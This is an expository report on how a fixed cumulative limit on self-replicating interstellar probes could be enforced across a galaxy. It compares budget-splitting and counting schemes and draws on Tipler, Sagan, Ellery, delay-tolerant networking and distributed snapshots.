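# Enforcing a total copy limit on self-replicating probes across a galaxy

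## What is a total copy limit, and why would anyone want one?

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star, mines asteroids or moons there, and builds working copies of itself, which leave for other stars and do the same. No one has built one. Physicists and engineers have discussed the idea for decades, mostly because it bears on whether other civilizations exist, since a single probe and its descendants could in principle visit every star in the galaxy. Self-replication also makes the probes hard to stop. A total copy limit is meant to stop them by requiring that the number of probes ever built, including the first, never exceed a fixed number N. Enforcing this limit is difficult because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across and no message can travel faster than light, so news from one edge can take 100,000 years to reach the other.

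### How copying fills a galaxy

The theory of self-replicating machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a constructor that reads its instructions twice, once to build the offspring and once to copy the instructions for the offspring's use. They add that the instructions may call for an offspring unlike its parent. This matters for any copy limit because a parent can then hand down a smaller permission to replicate than its own.

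According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, J. D. Bernal proposed a self-reproducing spacecraft 45 years before Michael Arbib drew attention to how fast the numbers of such machines could grow. An early engineering concept, from Robert Freitas in 1980, carried a 450-tonne robotic factory with excavators, chemical processors, a fabrication laboratory and assembly robots. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) updates the concept to use 3D printing and get metals, ceramics and volatiles from asteroids.

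If every probe, including each new copy, builds one copy per round, one probe becomes two, then four, then eight. After 37 rounds there are 2^37 probes, or about 137 billion (own arithmetic, assuming that no probe fails). *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) estimates that the galaxy has about 100 billion stars, give or take a factor of ten, so 37 rounds could produce enough probes for every star.

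Expansion would fall behind this doubling because the stars near the origin soon have their probes and later copies must fly farther to find an empty one, so the pace depends mainly on travel time. Ellery allows a few years for copying and about 100 years for an early flight at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c), and estimates roughly a million years for the whole galaxy. Frank Tipler, the physicist who did most to make the idea known, told The Independent that crossing the galaxy would take some 3 million years. He assumed that probes would fly at 0.9c but spend a century at each stop building a copy, so the front would advance at about one twenty-fifth of light speed. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes an earlier estimate of his, "less than 300 million years", which is still a small part of the galaxy's age of around 10 billion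 years.

### The dispute between Tipler and Sagan

The question of limiting replication arose from an argument about extraterrestrials. In 1975, Michael Hart took their absence from Earth as evidence that no other civilization exists in the galaxy. Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, added an economic argument. A civilization that explores with self-replicating probes needs to build only a few, and those produce the rest "with no further expense to the original species", as Tipler put it in a passage reproduced on the interstellar-flight website Centauri Dreams. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters with his reply in the March 1982 Physics Today, Tipler estimated that a slow probe with a 1,000-ton payload would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars. A government might pay for a few probes at that price, but hardly for a hundred billion. Since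 self-replicating probes would be cheap for their makers and spread quickly, and since none are here, Tipler concluded that nobody had sent any.

One of those letters came from Gregory Benford, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine. He objected that cosmic rays would alter the machines' instructions, that no template is certain to copy itself faithfully, and that Tipler's argument depended on "the awesome power of unlimited doubling". He thought a society able to plan a thousand years ahead would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs of home. At the local density that Ellery gives, 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, a sphere with a radius of 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light-years) holds some 16 million stars (own arithmetic, assuming the same density throughout). With one probe per star, Benford's limit on distance is therefore equivalent to a limit of roughly 16 million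 copies.

Carl Sagan and William Newman went further in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1983). By Wiley's account, they held that no prudent civilization would release such probes at all, because a mutation might lead the machines to attack their makers' world, or to overcome any reasonable limit on their reproduction and convert all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Sagan and Newman assumed much faster replication than Tipler did (Centauri Dreams, *Science Fiction and the Probe*, 2012), but slower replication would only postpone the same end. Starting from one probe, about 37 doublings would produce enough for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion, and the doubling would not stop there by itself. At 1,000 tons a probe, about 80 more doublings, or 117 in all, would use up the mass of 100 billion Suns (own arithmetic, ignoring travel time and whether the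 matter is usable).

Tipler had already conceded the danger. Wiley reports Tipler's argument, from the 1980 paper, that engineers, unlike evolution, can design restrictions into a machine so deeply that any mutated offspring would be stillborn. Wiley considers this one of the best answers to Sagan and Newman. He suggests that a checksum (a short number computed from the instructions, which no longer matches if they change) might be enough, and he estimates that the risk of a runaway is far below one person's risk of cancer. Ellery has since proposed an inherited cap on the number of replications.

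However, the checksum answers only half of the objection, because it stops damaged probes but not undamaged ones, which also keep doubling and using up matter. To stop those, the makers have to build a limit on the total number of copies into the design and decide which probes may still build when that limit is close.

Tipler later raised a different difficulty in a December 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued that an intelligent machine would be a person, and that nobody may restrict a person's reproduction because of what that person is made of. On this view, imposing a copy limit on sufficiently intelligent probes would be wrong. This does not conflict with his earlier point, which was only that engineers can prevent faulty copies. Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, focuses instead on the makers and asks them to take responsibility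 for what their probes do. More recently, Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, again recommends the probes as a rational way to investigate the galaxy, while Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) still describes them as controversial.

### What the limit counts

The copy limit N applies to the cumulative total, which is the number of probes ever built, including those that no longer work. This total never falls, even when failures reduce the live population, which is the number of probes working at a given time.

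The difference between a limit on live probes and a limit on total copies grows with time. Suppose the makers want 1,000 working probes and each lasts a million years. Keeping 1,000 in service for a billion years takes a million probes (own arithmetic, assuming replacements are built exactly as needed), and the total keeps rising after that. A live limit of 1,000 allows all these replacements, but under a total copy limit of 1,000, probes that fail after the last copy is built can't be replaced, and eventually none are left working.

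The two are easy to mix up in a calculation. Ellery's paper gives a population of 424 billion after 24 generations. In his formula, each probe adds two offspring per generation and keeps working, so the population triples each generation. He then sums the populations of all 24 generations. If the parents survive, this sum counts an old probe again in every generation it lives through. Counting each probe once, the cumulative total would be 3^24, or about 282 billion (own arithmetic).

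The harsher rule, which also counts dead probes, fits two motives for restraint that Benford mentioned. The makers may want the materials of other systems later, and future life elsewhere may need them. In both cases the harm comes from the material that probes use up, and a dead probe has used up ore just as a working one has. A total limit also restricts the risk of mutation, because each replication is another chance of a copying error and a limit of N probes allows at most N − 1 replications. A limit on the live population suits other worries, such as how many machines might act against someone at once.

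A limit on copies per parent does not cap the total number of probes. If each probe may build two copies and every probe does, there will be about 275 billion probes by the 37th generation (own arithmetic, counting all generations). Even one copy per parent allows an endless line of descendants. A limit of one probe per star does cap the total if nobody replaces failed probes, but the cap is the number of stars, around 100 billion, which may be far more than the makers want. It also requires each arriving probe to find out whether another has already claimed the star or is on its way there. A total copy limit, however, does not restrict where the probes are, so all N of them could sit around one star.

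### Why distance matters

This limit would be easy to enforce inside one factory, where a single counter could approve every new copy. Across interstellar distances, probes would be too far from the counter to get quick approval. The table shows how long a message takes to cross three distances and how many times a population could double in that time. I calculated the doublings myself, assuming one per century and unlimited material.

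| Path | One-way message | Question and reply | Doublings during the one-way message |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | fewer than 1 |
| From the Sun to the galactic centre | about 26,000 years | about 52,000 years | about 260 |
| Across the disc | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years | about 1,000 |

The last column shows how much room there is for error, since 37 doublings are enough for the whole galaxy. It isn't a forecast, because crowding and travel would end the doubling long before it reached 260. If a flight to the next star takes a century, a probe can send a question to its parent's star and get an answer within ten years. Neighbours can therefore coordinate quickly, but coordination across the galaxy is very slow, and N is a limit on the whole galaxy.

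### Why the live population has no single value "now"

Delay alone would leave a definite number of working probes that nobody could yet know. Special relativity removes even that, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If two events are simultaneous for one observer and lie a distance L apart, then for an observer moving along the line between them at speed v they differ in time by

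Δt = γvL/c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

For v = 0.1c and L = 100,000 light-years, γ is about 1.005 and Δt comes to about 10,000 years (own arithmetic).

Observers moving relative to one another can give different live populations for the same moment and all be correct. If a probe breaks down at the far edge of the galaxy, an observer at rest at the near edge might later work out from the evidence that it happened at noon today. For a second observer, who passed her at noon flying towards the far edge at 0.1c, the breakdown was already about 10,000 years in the past at that moment. For a third, who passed her at the same time and speed but in the opposite direction, it was still about 10,000 years in the future. The makers could settle the matter by convention, for instance by using the time measured by an observer at rest relative to the galactic centre. The live population would then have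 a definite value at each moment, but a probe at one edge would still wait up to 100,000 years for evidence from the other.

The number of probes built "so far" across the galaxy depends on the observer in the same way. The count becomes definite if it covers only a past light cone, the set of all events from which light could have reached a given place by a given moment. Light has the same speed for every observer, so everyone agrees on which events belong to that set and how many probe constructions are among them. Even with perfect communications, a probe at that place and moment could not know about constructions outside the set. The count over all of time is also the same for every observer, because the order of the constructions does not affect it. N limits this all-time count, so a total copy limit, unlike a limit on the live population, has an exact meaning without any agreement about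 clocks.

### Two ways to enforce it

A budget scheme gives the first probe a budget of N, meaning that it and all its descendants may total at most N probes. Each time a probe replicates, it gives part of its budget to the offspring and keeps the rest. A probe with a budget of 1 may not replicate.

In a counting scheme, the probes report their numbers to one another and stop building copies when the reported total reaches the limit, N. Because reports arrive late, the probes may also need to reach consensus before building each copy, which means that separate machines agree on a single decision despite delays and failures.

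## How can a fixed budget limit the total without any messages?

A budget scheme needs no messages because each probe carries a budget that determines whether it may replicate. The budget is a whole number s, and the first probe starts with s = N. To replicate, a probe splits s into two positive whole numbers, a and b, that add up to s. It keeps a and gives b to its offspring. A probe with a budget of 1 can't make this split, so it may not replicate.

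The budget includes its holder, so a probe with s = 5 allows for itself and at most four descendants. If it builds an offspring and gives it 2, the parent keeps 3, which allows for itself and two more probes. The offspring's 2 allows for itself and one more, so the total is still at most five.

### Why the total can't exceed N

Imagine a list of every probe ever built, each with its current budget, or its last one if it has broken down. At the start the list has a single entry, N. Each replication replaces an entry s with two entries, a and b, that add up to s, so the sum of the list stays at N. Every entry is at least 1. If the list contains k probes, then

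k ≤ s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ = N.

Broken probes stay on the list, so this is a limit on the cumulative total and not just on the live population.

Adding up the budgets seems to require a single moment across the whole galaxy, and observers in relative motion disagree about such moments. A second proof avoids the problem by following lines of descent. Let T(s) be the largest number of probes that a holder of budget s and all its future descendants can amount to. T(1) = 1, since a holder of 1 may not replicate. Now suppose that T(k) ≤ k for every k smaller than s. A holder of s that replicates leaves one holder of a and one of b, both smaller than s, so its family can number at most

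T(a) + T(b) ≤ a + b = s.

Therefore T(2) ≤ 2, T(3) ≤ 3, and so on up to T(N) ≤ N. Each division happens inside one probe, so the proof doesn't depend on clocks or messages, and N is a hard bound however far apart the probes are.

### From the first probe to the eighth

With N = 8 and equal shares, the probes use up the budget in three rounds. The letters show the order in which the probes appear.

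| Round | Replications | Budgets afterwards | Probes built so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A 8 | 1 |
| 1 | A builds B | A 4, B 4 | 2 |
| 2 | A builds C, B builds D | A 2, B 2, C 2, D 2 | 4 |
| 3 | A builds E, B builds F, C builds G, D builds H | 1 each | 8 |

H is the last probe. The budgets add up to 8 in every row. After the third round, no probe has a budget above 1, so all eight stop replicating without needing a signal that the others have stopped.

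Unequal shares produce the same total. Suppose A keeps 5 and gives B 3. B keeps 2 and gives C 1. A then keeps 1 and gives D 4, and D shares its 4 equally with E. B, D and E now hold 2 each, and each builds one more probe (F, G and H). Again there are eight probes after seven replications. In general, N − 1 replications use up a budget of N, since each one adds a single probe.

### What the proof assumes

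When a probe divides its budget s, the two parts must add up to exactly s. If a probe with s = 7 rounds both halves up to 4, the sum rises to 8, and the total may exceed the limit by one probe.

No probe may use a share twice. A parent that gives away 4 of its 8 must treat only 4 as its own afterward. The parent should lower its own number before it hands over the share, because a power failure could interrupt the process. In that order, an interruption can at worst lose the share, which leaves the total below N. If the parent hands over the share first, an interruption might leave it with 8 and the offspring with 4, which together allow 12 probes.

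The limit also requires that a probe with s = 1 never build another, and that a new probe start with its share of the budget rather than a copy of its parent's number. The second requirement conflicts with a common definition of self-replication. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen, in *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems*, define a self-replicating system as one that produces exact replicas of itself, which produce exact replicas in turn. An exact replica of a probe with a budget of 8 would also have a budget of 8, as would all its descendants, and the total would have no limit. The parent must therefore write the share into the offspring as a separate step after copying the instructions. Von Neumann's constructor allows this because its instructions can call for an offspring unlike the parent.

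Finally, the makers must issue the budget only once. If they launch ten probes at the start, the ten budgets must add up to N.

The proof doesn't depend on flight speed, the number of stars or how long probes last. Storing the budget takes almost no memory, since 100 billion fits into 37 binary digits (own arithmetic).

### Equal and unequal shares

The bound holds however the budget is divided, so the makers can choose the shares for other reasons, such as speed. If each probe builds one copy per round, the number of probes can at most double each round, so no rule can produce N probes in fewer than log₂N rounds. Halving the budget reaches this minimum, rounded up to a whole round. The table compares halving with three other rules for N = 1,000 (own arithmetic). It assumes that every probe with budget left builds one copy per round and that none fails. Where a half or a tenth isn't a whole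 number, the offspring gets the smaller part, but at least 1.

| Share given to each offspring | Rounds until all 1,000 exist | Copies built by the first probe | Generations after the first probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| a tenth | 58 | 58 | 3 |
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 1 |
| all but 1 | 999 | 1 | 999 |

At one round per century, halving takes 1,000 years. The two slowest rules take about 100,000 years because only one probe at a time has any budget left to divide.

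Halving the budget at each generation is faster, but it doesn't reach as far. Neighbouring stars are about 6 light-years apart on average at the local density, so if each offspring flies only to a neighbouring star, nine generations of halving can get no more than about 60 light-years from the origin. A line of 999 generations, in which each probe passes on all but 1 of its budget, could get about 6,000 light-years away if it ran straight (own arithmetic). The makers could use such a line to reach a distant region and switch to halving there.

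Equal shares also waste budget when some probes have fewer places to settle than others. Suppose the first probe has a budget of 1,000 and gives 500 to an offspring that settles in a small, isolated group of stars. If only 20 other stars are within its range, each with room for one probe, that offspring and its descendants use 21 of the 500 and leave 479 unused. The total can then reach only 521. If the parent had given that offspring 21 and kept 979, the total could still have reached 1,000.

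The best share is therefore roughly proportional to the number of free targets that the offspring and its descendants can reach. A parent can estimate this number from a star catalogue alone only if no other probes are heading for the same stars. Freitas and Merkle describe a related crowding effect on a surface covered with identical replicators that can't move, where growth continues only at the boundary because the units inside have no free sides. Similarly, budget held in a settled region far from the front would have few uses unless its holder could launch copies over long distances.

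### How halving works in computer networks

Engineers have tested the halving rule in networks of devices, such as vehicle radios or wildlife tracking collars, that can exchange data only when they happen to come near each other. Usually, no connected path links a message's sender to its destination. In the simplest method, epidemic routing, each device that has the message copies it to every device it meets. This is fast when traffic is light, but it uses a lot of energy and bandwidth.

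In *Spray and wait* (2005), Spyropoulos, Psounis and Raghavendra proposed a scheme that limits the number of copies of a message, and they analysed it further in *Efficient Routing in Intermittently Connected Mobile Networks* (2008). In the binary version, the sender starts with an allowance of L copies, including its own. Whenever a device with an allowance above 1 meets a device without the message, it hands over a copy and half its allowance. A device whose allowance has fallen to 1 keeps its copy until it meets the destination. The allowance follows the same arithmetic as a probe's budget, so no more than L devices ever carry the message, not counting the destination.

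Spyropoulos and colleagues prove that halving distributes the copies in the shortest expected time if all devices move independently and in the same random pattern. They draw each way of splitting as a tree, with L at the top, the two parts of each number below it, and 1s at the ends. Every tree has the same number of entries, but the balanced tree for halving has the most devices with an allowance above 1 at each level, so it offers the most chances of a further handover.

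They then used a computer simulation to compare Spray and Wait with epidemic routing, two restricted kinds of flooding, and a method that passes a single copy from device to device. One hundred devices moved around a square of 500 by 500 units, each able to transmit over a distance of 10 units. Each device sent messages to a random destination, for a total of about 200 messages in the lightest traffic and about 1,000 in the heaviest. Spray and Wait allowed about 10 to 15 copies of each message.

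Spray and Wait made the fewest transmissions under all conditions. It delivered messages only slightly later than the flooding methods in light traffic, and sooner than any other method in heavy traffic or with little bandwidth. Most methods delivered over 90 percent of messages, but Epidemic routing fell below 50 percent in the heaviest traffic with low bandwidth because its own copies congested the network.

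Every device in these simulations followed the rule, so they measured how much the limit reduced performance, not whether it holds. The reduction was small as long as some devices travelled widely. When devices moved by random walk, in small steps with no set direction, the copies stayed near the sender and delays could become long. Spyropoulos and colleagues point out that more copies would not have helped much, since the devices rarely met new ones. Probes are more like these devices than the widely travelling ones, because copies start near their parent, where free targets become scarce.

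In a variant called Spray and Focus, a device with one copy left can pass it to another device that has met the destination more recently, which moves the copy without adding one. In a simulation where devices spent most of their time in home areas, Spray and Focus delivered messages five to six times faster than Spray and Wait. A probe with a stranded budget could similarly fly on to a region with free stars, if its makers equip it to launch again. This move leaves the sum of the budgets unchanged and needs no message.

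The proof that halving is fastest depends on all devices moving alike. *Efficient Routing for Safety Applications in Vehicular Networks* gives the same condition and separately treats networks that don't meet it. Probes don't meet it because one at the edge of the settled region has far more free stars within reach than one in the middle.

A parent that doesn't know where the opportunities are can hold back part of its budget. Bulut, Wang and Szymanski apply this idea to messages with a deadline in *Minimizing Average Spraying Cost for Routing in Delay Tolerant Networks*. Their sender distributes a few copies, waits, and distributes more only if the message has not arrived. By their formula, if 10 initial copies would deliver 99.3 percent of messages on time, the sender can match that rate by starting with 6 and adding 12 more, if needed, two-thirds of the way to the deadline. This uses about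 7.6 copies on average (own arithmetic, for one choice of values).

However, the largest number of copies in this example rises from 10 to 18. For a message, the average matters most because it determines how much of the network's resources the copies use. A copy limit restricts the largest number, so probes could hold back part of N but could not add to it later. In the network scheme, devices still waiting to send copies must also learn that the message has been delivered. A parent probe would have to rely on its own observations and survive long enough to use the reserve.

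### Where the principle comes from

Database engineers were dividing up limited quantities in advance well before Spray and Wait. In 1986, O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* described a way for many users to change one number, such as a warehouse's stock, at the same time. Databases usually kept two clerks from selling the same goods by locking everyone else out of the record until the first sale was complete. O'Neil's method sets aside only the quantity that a sale may need and leaves the rest available. Bankers call money held like this escrow, and O'Neil notes that businesses had used the idea for centuries.

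The method tracks the lowest level the stock could reach. In O'Neil's example, the stock is 100. One sale sets aside 50, so the stock could fall to 50. A second sale requests 50 on condition that at least 20 remain. The system rejects the request, because nothing would remain if both sales went through. It accepts the second sale's next request, for 20 on condition that at least 30 remain. When the first sale requests another 20, the system rejects it, since only 10 might be left and the second sale has a guarantee of 30. Each guarantee holds whether or not the other sales go through, so no clerk has to wait for them to finish.

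O'Neil saw that this would help when communication fails. A company doing business on several continents would put the money for one deal into a separate account. If a hurricane or a revolution then cut off one of the offices, the rest of the company could carry on, without freezing its whole bank account until every office had reported. A probe's makers are in a similar position, except that they know from the start that contact will be slow.

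Unlike a probe's budget, O'Neil's method sets quantities aside for individual transactions and returns whatever they don't use to the common stock. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro, 2018) describes a later form that is closer to the probes' case. Several computers keep copies of a counter that must never fall below zero, and each may subtract a fixed amount without contacting the others. If the counter stands at 100 and four computers may each subtract 25, they can't push it below zero, even if they lose contact completely. A computer that has used up its 25 must either refuse further requests or get some of another's allowance.

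That last step requires a message, so holders of a probe budget that can't communicate must skip it. Probes also create new holders as they spread, whereas the computers in the example already exist when they receive their allowances. The splitting rule therefore takes each new holder's allowance out of its parent's.

### Limits on generations and offspring

A probe's makers can also cap the total without messages by limiting how many offspring each probe builds and how many generations there can be. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) analyzed several growth options mathematically in a NASA report on self-replicating systems. *Population Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, a later NASA study, develops one of these options, in which each machine may build n replicas, one after another, and each replica may have at most m ancestors.

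Suppose each probe may build at most h offspring in its lifetime, and lines of descent may run for at most G generations after the first probe. The first probe has up to h offspring, they have up to h² between them, and so on. The cumulative total is therefore at most

1 + h + h² + … + h^G,

which equals (h^(G+1) − 1)/(h − 1) when h is greater than 1. For h = 2 and G = 2, this gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

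A limit on offspring per parent doesn't cap the total by itself. Neither does a limit on generations, because the first probe could keep building first-generation copies forever.

If every probe obeys, the two limits together give a hard bound, as a budget does, but they allow fewer possible totals. With two offspring per probe (h = 2), the totals on either side of 1,000 are 511 and 1,023. Allowing 31 offspring each over two generations comes closer, at 993 probes, but a budget can be set to exactly 1,000.

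These limits also slow the population's growth. Freitas and Merkle give the number of replication cycles as G times h, since each parent builds its offspring one after another. With h = 2 and G = 36, the limit is about 137 billion probes, and the last one appears after 72 cycles. With a budget of the same size, halved at each replication, reaching the total would take 37 cycles (own arithmetic), because parents keep building while they have budget left instead of stopping after two copies.

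### Ellery's design

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes a hardware generation counter. Its design is based on telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which get shorter when a cell divides. The machine keeps its instructions in magnetic core memory, an old technology that stores each binary digit in a small magnetic ring and withstands radiation well. The memory has a tail of blank cells, one for each replication still allowed.

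Before copying itself, the machine removes one cell from its own tail. A second counter then sets how many offspring it builds in that generation, normally two. The machine assembles blank hardware for each offspring, with a tail the same length as its own shortened one, and then copies the instructions into it. Ellery prefers removing a cell to changing a stored number because he considers removal more robust.

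The parent must shorten its own tail because, unlike a dividing cell, it still exists after replication. If it shortened only its offspring's tails, it could keep building offspring indefinitely.

His formula for the population after i generations is P = (1 + r)^i, where r is the number of offspring per generation. With r = 2, there are 9 machines after two generations. There would be only 7 (1 + 2 + 4) if each parent stopped after its first two offspring.

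Ellery calculates his two totals for r = 2 differently. His 1.5 million for 13 generations is close to the formula's 3^13, or about 1.6 million. His 424 billion for 24 generations is the sum of the powers of 3 from 3^0 to 3^24, which counts survivors repeatedly. Under his own rules, the cumulative total can't exceed 3^24, or about 282 billion (own arithmetic).

Ellery warns that the second counter is the weak point. He considers the system reliable for one offspring per generation, but two offspring with equal tails require an extra counting loop, such as a toggle switch. If that loop fails, the machine may replicate without control, which he compares to cancer. A machine stuck in the loop could build any number of offspring, all with the same tail, without removing another cell.

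As a last safeguard, he proposes storing a computer virus in the machine's memory. If the machine began a third offspring in the same generation, the virus would start and overwrite the settings of the neural networks that control the machine, so they could no longer run replication. This might stop a machine whose second counter had failed, but only if the part that detects the third offspring still worked.

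The makers could leave out the second counter and have the machine remove a cell before every copy. The total could then be at most 2^C, where C is the number of cells at the start. Ellery chose two offspring per machine for speed, since the machines then reach 1.5 million in 13 generations instead of 20 or 21. But if a machine builds one copy at a time, a generation with two offspring takes twice as long. Thirteen such generations take 26 construction periods, while 21 generations with one offspring take 21 and allow about 2.1 million machines (own arithmetic, assuming every copy takes equally long). On these assumptions, the second counter adds a risk and saves no time.

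### One more generation or one more probe

With one copy per cell, Ellery's counter is equivalent to a budget that the probes halve at each replication. A probe with C cells may have a family of up to 2^C probes. After one replication, parent and offspring each have C − 1 cells and may each have a family of up to 2^(C−1), for a total of 2^C. The counter records how many times the probe may halve its budget of 2^C.

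A small error in a generation counter can have a large effect because one extra cell doubles the maximum size of a probe's family, or triples it in the version with two offspring per generation. In that version, if the first probe left with 25 cells instead of 24, the limit would rise from about 282 billion to about 847 billion. One extra cell in a probe whose tail should be used up would add only two probes. With a budget, one extra unit adds one probe, whether the mistake occurs in the first probe or the last (own arithmetic).

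However, a fault can change a budget by more than one unit. If a probe stores a budget of up to 100 billion in 37 binary digits, an error in the highest digit can add about 69 billion. The makers could avoid this by representing each unit with a physical cell that the parent detaches and gives to its offspring. At the density that Ellery gives for magnetic core memory, a million cells fill one cubic metre, so this might work for N = 1 million. For N = 100 billion, the first probe would need to carry 100,000 cubic metres of cells, whereas Ellery's tail for a limit of 282 billion has only 24 cells.

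## What happens if probes stop when a running count reaches the limit?

A counting scheme lets any probe build copies while the total is below N. Because no probe has its own budget, permission to build can't be stranded in an isolated group of stars, as 479 units of budget were in the earlier example. But enforcing the limit depends on messages arriving in time.

In the simplest version, each probe reports to a centre whenever it builds a copy. The centre, which could be the first probe, counts the reports. When the count reaches the limit N, the centre broadcasts a stop order, and every probe that receives the order stops building copies for good.

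*Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) models a similar reporting network, though for exploration and not to enforce a limit. Each new probe reports when it reaches its star, and its ancestors relay the report one after another back to the makers. The equations include each report's travel time at the speed of light. They also identify each probe by its birth order and those of its ancestors, which would let a centre recognize duplicate reports.

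If copies are reported only on arrival, the count misses any that fail in flight, even though they belong to the cumulative total. The parent should therefore report each copy before starting to build it. If the parent then breaks down before finishing the copy, the count is one too high, and the total stays below the limit N.

### What a snapshot records

The centre could also periodically ask all probes how many copies they have built. Their answers would refer to different times, a familiar problem in computer networks. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how to combine such answers into a consistent record.

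They illustrate the problem with two computers that pass a single token back and forth. Suppose an observer records that the first computer has the token. The computer then sends it, and the observer records the connection while the token is on its way. The combined record contains two tokens. If the observer instead records the connection before the computer sends the token, and records the computer afterward, the combined record contains none.

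Chandy and Lamport prevent both errors with a special message called a marker. A computer records its own state and then sends a marker along every outgoing connection before it sends anything else. When a computer receives its first marker, it records its own state at once and records the connection that carried the marker as empty. For every other incoming connection, it records the messages that arrive between then and that connection's marker. The resulting snapshot covers every computer and every message in transit.

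The method assumes that connections lose nothing and deliver messages in the order sent. A snapshot of where the probes are would break the second assumption, because a radio marker would overtake an offspring that had left earlier at 0.1c. The snapshot would then miss the offspring, which would be recorded as having left its parent's star but not as having reached its destination. Counting copies where they are built avoids this problem.

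Even a correct snapshot may not match the state of the system at any single moment. Suppose probe A builds a copy, and distant probe B builds one an hour later. The snapshot may record A before it builds its copy and B after it builds its own, a combination that never existed. Chandy and Lamport prove only that the events between the start and end of the snapshot could have happened in a different order that passed through the recorded state and led to the same outcome.

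This mismatch matters little for a cumulative total. The total never falls, so the recorded number lies between the totals at the start and end of the snapshot. Since the total rises one probe at a time, it must have equalled the recorded number at some moment during the snapshot. A live population can both rise and fall in that time, so the recorded number may not match the population at any moment. If budget shares move between probes, as the token does, an audit needs the markers to count each share once.

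A greater difficulty is that the answer may be out of date when it arrives. "The total has reached N" is what Chandy and Lamport call a stable property, meaning that once it becomes true it stays true. If a snapshot shows that the total has reached N, that is still true when the snapshot ends, but a total that was below N when the snapshot began may have reached N since. From the middle of the galaxy, a marker takes 50,000 years to reach the edge, and the answers take another 50,000 to return. A probe needs to know that the total is below N before it can safely build a copy, and that information would be 100,000 years out of date.

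### How far the front overshoots

The number of extra copies the delay allows depends on how the population grows. In the simplest case, the settled region expands at a constant speed, with one probe at each suitable star. Probes behind the front have no free stars nearby, so all new copies appear at the front. Freitas and Merkle quote an early description of this pattern, in which machines reproduce each time they travel a fixed distance, forming an expanding sphere of constant density.

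Suppose the total reaches N when the region has radius r, with the centre in the middle. Measuring distance in light-years and time in years, the front gets there after r/β years. The last report takes r years to reach the centre, which sends the stop order at time r/β + r. If the order catches the front at radius R, it arrives at time r/β + r + R. The front reaches the same radius at time R/β, so

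r/β + r + R = R/β, which gives R = r(1 + β)/(1 − β).

If the front expands at a tenth of light speed (β = 0.1), the total reaches N after 250,000 years, when the front is at r = 25,000 light-years. The news reaches the centre 25,000 years later, when the front is at 27,500 light-years. A stop order sent immediately at light speed catches the front at about 30,600 light-years, about 56,000 years after the total reached N (own arithmetic).

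In a flat disc of stars, the number of probes grows with the square of the radius, so this ratio of 1.22 means 1.49 times as many probes as the limit allows. In a sphere, the number grows with the cube of the radius. The Milky Way's disc is roughly 1,000 light-years thick, so a sphere is the better model for settled regions much smaller than that, and a disc is better for larger ones.

The table gives the overshoot for four front speeds. In the slowest case, probes hop 10 light-years at 0.1c and stop for 500 years at each star, so they cover 10 light-years every 600 years and β is about 0.017. Tipler assumed a front with β = 0.04. All values are this report's own calculations and assume constant density, a constant front speed, no lost messages and immediate obedience.

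| β | Final radius ÷ r | Disc population ÷ limit | Sphere population ÷ limit | Count at which to stop a disc if N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 935,000 |
| 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.27 | 852,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.83 | 669,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 111,000 |

If the front expanded at half the speed of light (β = 0.5) and the count reached the limit when the front was 25,000 light-years out, the front would reach 75,000 light-years before the stop order caught it. That is beyond the edge of the galaxy, so the probes would already have settled the whole disc.

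The slow front overshoots the limit by only about 7 percent in a disc, because its probes spend most of their time at stops and advance little while the messages travel. Real probes may be even slower. In Freitas (1980), *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, a newly arrived probe needs 500 years to build a factory, and the factory needs another 500 to build the first copy. With 1,000-year stops, the overshoot falls to about 4 percent (own arithmetic).

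The probes could also broadcast their reports to one another instead of sending them to a centre. A report from the opposite edge of the region would cross the middle, so it would arrive no sooner than an order from the centre. Reports from closer probes would arrive earlier, which would reduce the overshoot but not eliminate it.

The makers can allow for a predictable overshoot by ordering the stop early. The last column shows the count at which the centre should send the order for the front to stop at a million probes. This only works if the makers know the front's maximum speed. If they plan for β = 0.1 and the front moves at 0.12, the total ends about 8 percent above N (own arithmetic).

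The density of stars also affects how many copies are built before the order arrives. Valdes and Freitas assume about 20 times as many suitable stars per cubic light-year in the galaxy's outer core as in the disc, so a front that had already entered the outer core could build far more copies than the makers had allowed for. To guarantee the limit, the makers would have to plan for the fastest front and the highest density of stars, and the probes would usually stop well short of N. If the makers could predict the expansion exactly, they could give every probe a stopping date before launch and wouldn't need a count.

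### When doubling outruns the message

The formula no longer applies if probes can keep building at stars they have already settled. A report to a centre 25,000 light-years away and the order sent back take 50,000 years in total. In that time, a population that doubles every 500 years could double 100 times, growing by a factor of about 10^30 (own arithmetic, assuming unlimited material).

In Freitas's design, the doubling time is somewhat longer because each new probe must build a factory before it makes its first copy. If travel took no time, the population would double about every 720 years, which still allows 69 doublings (own arithmetic).

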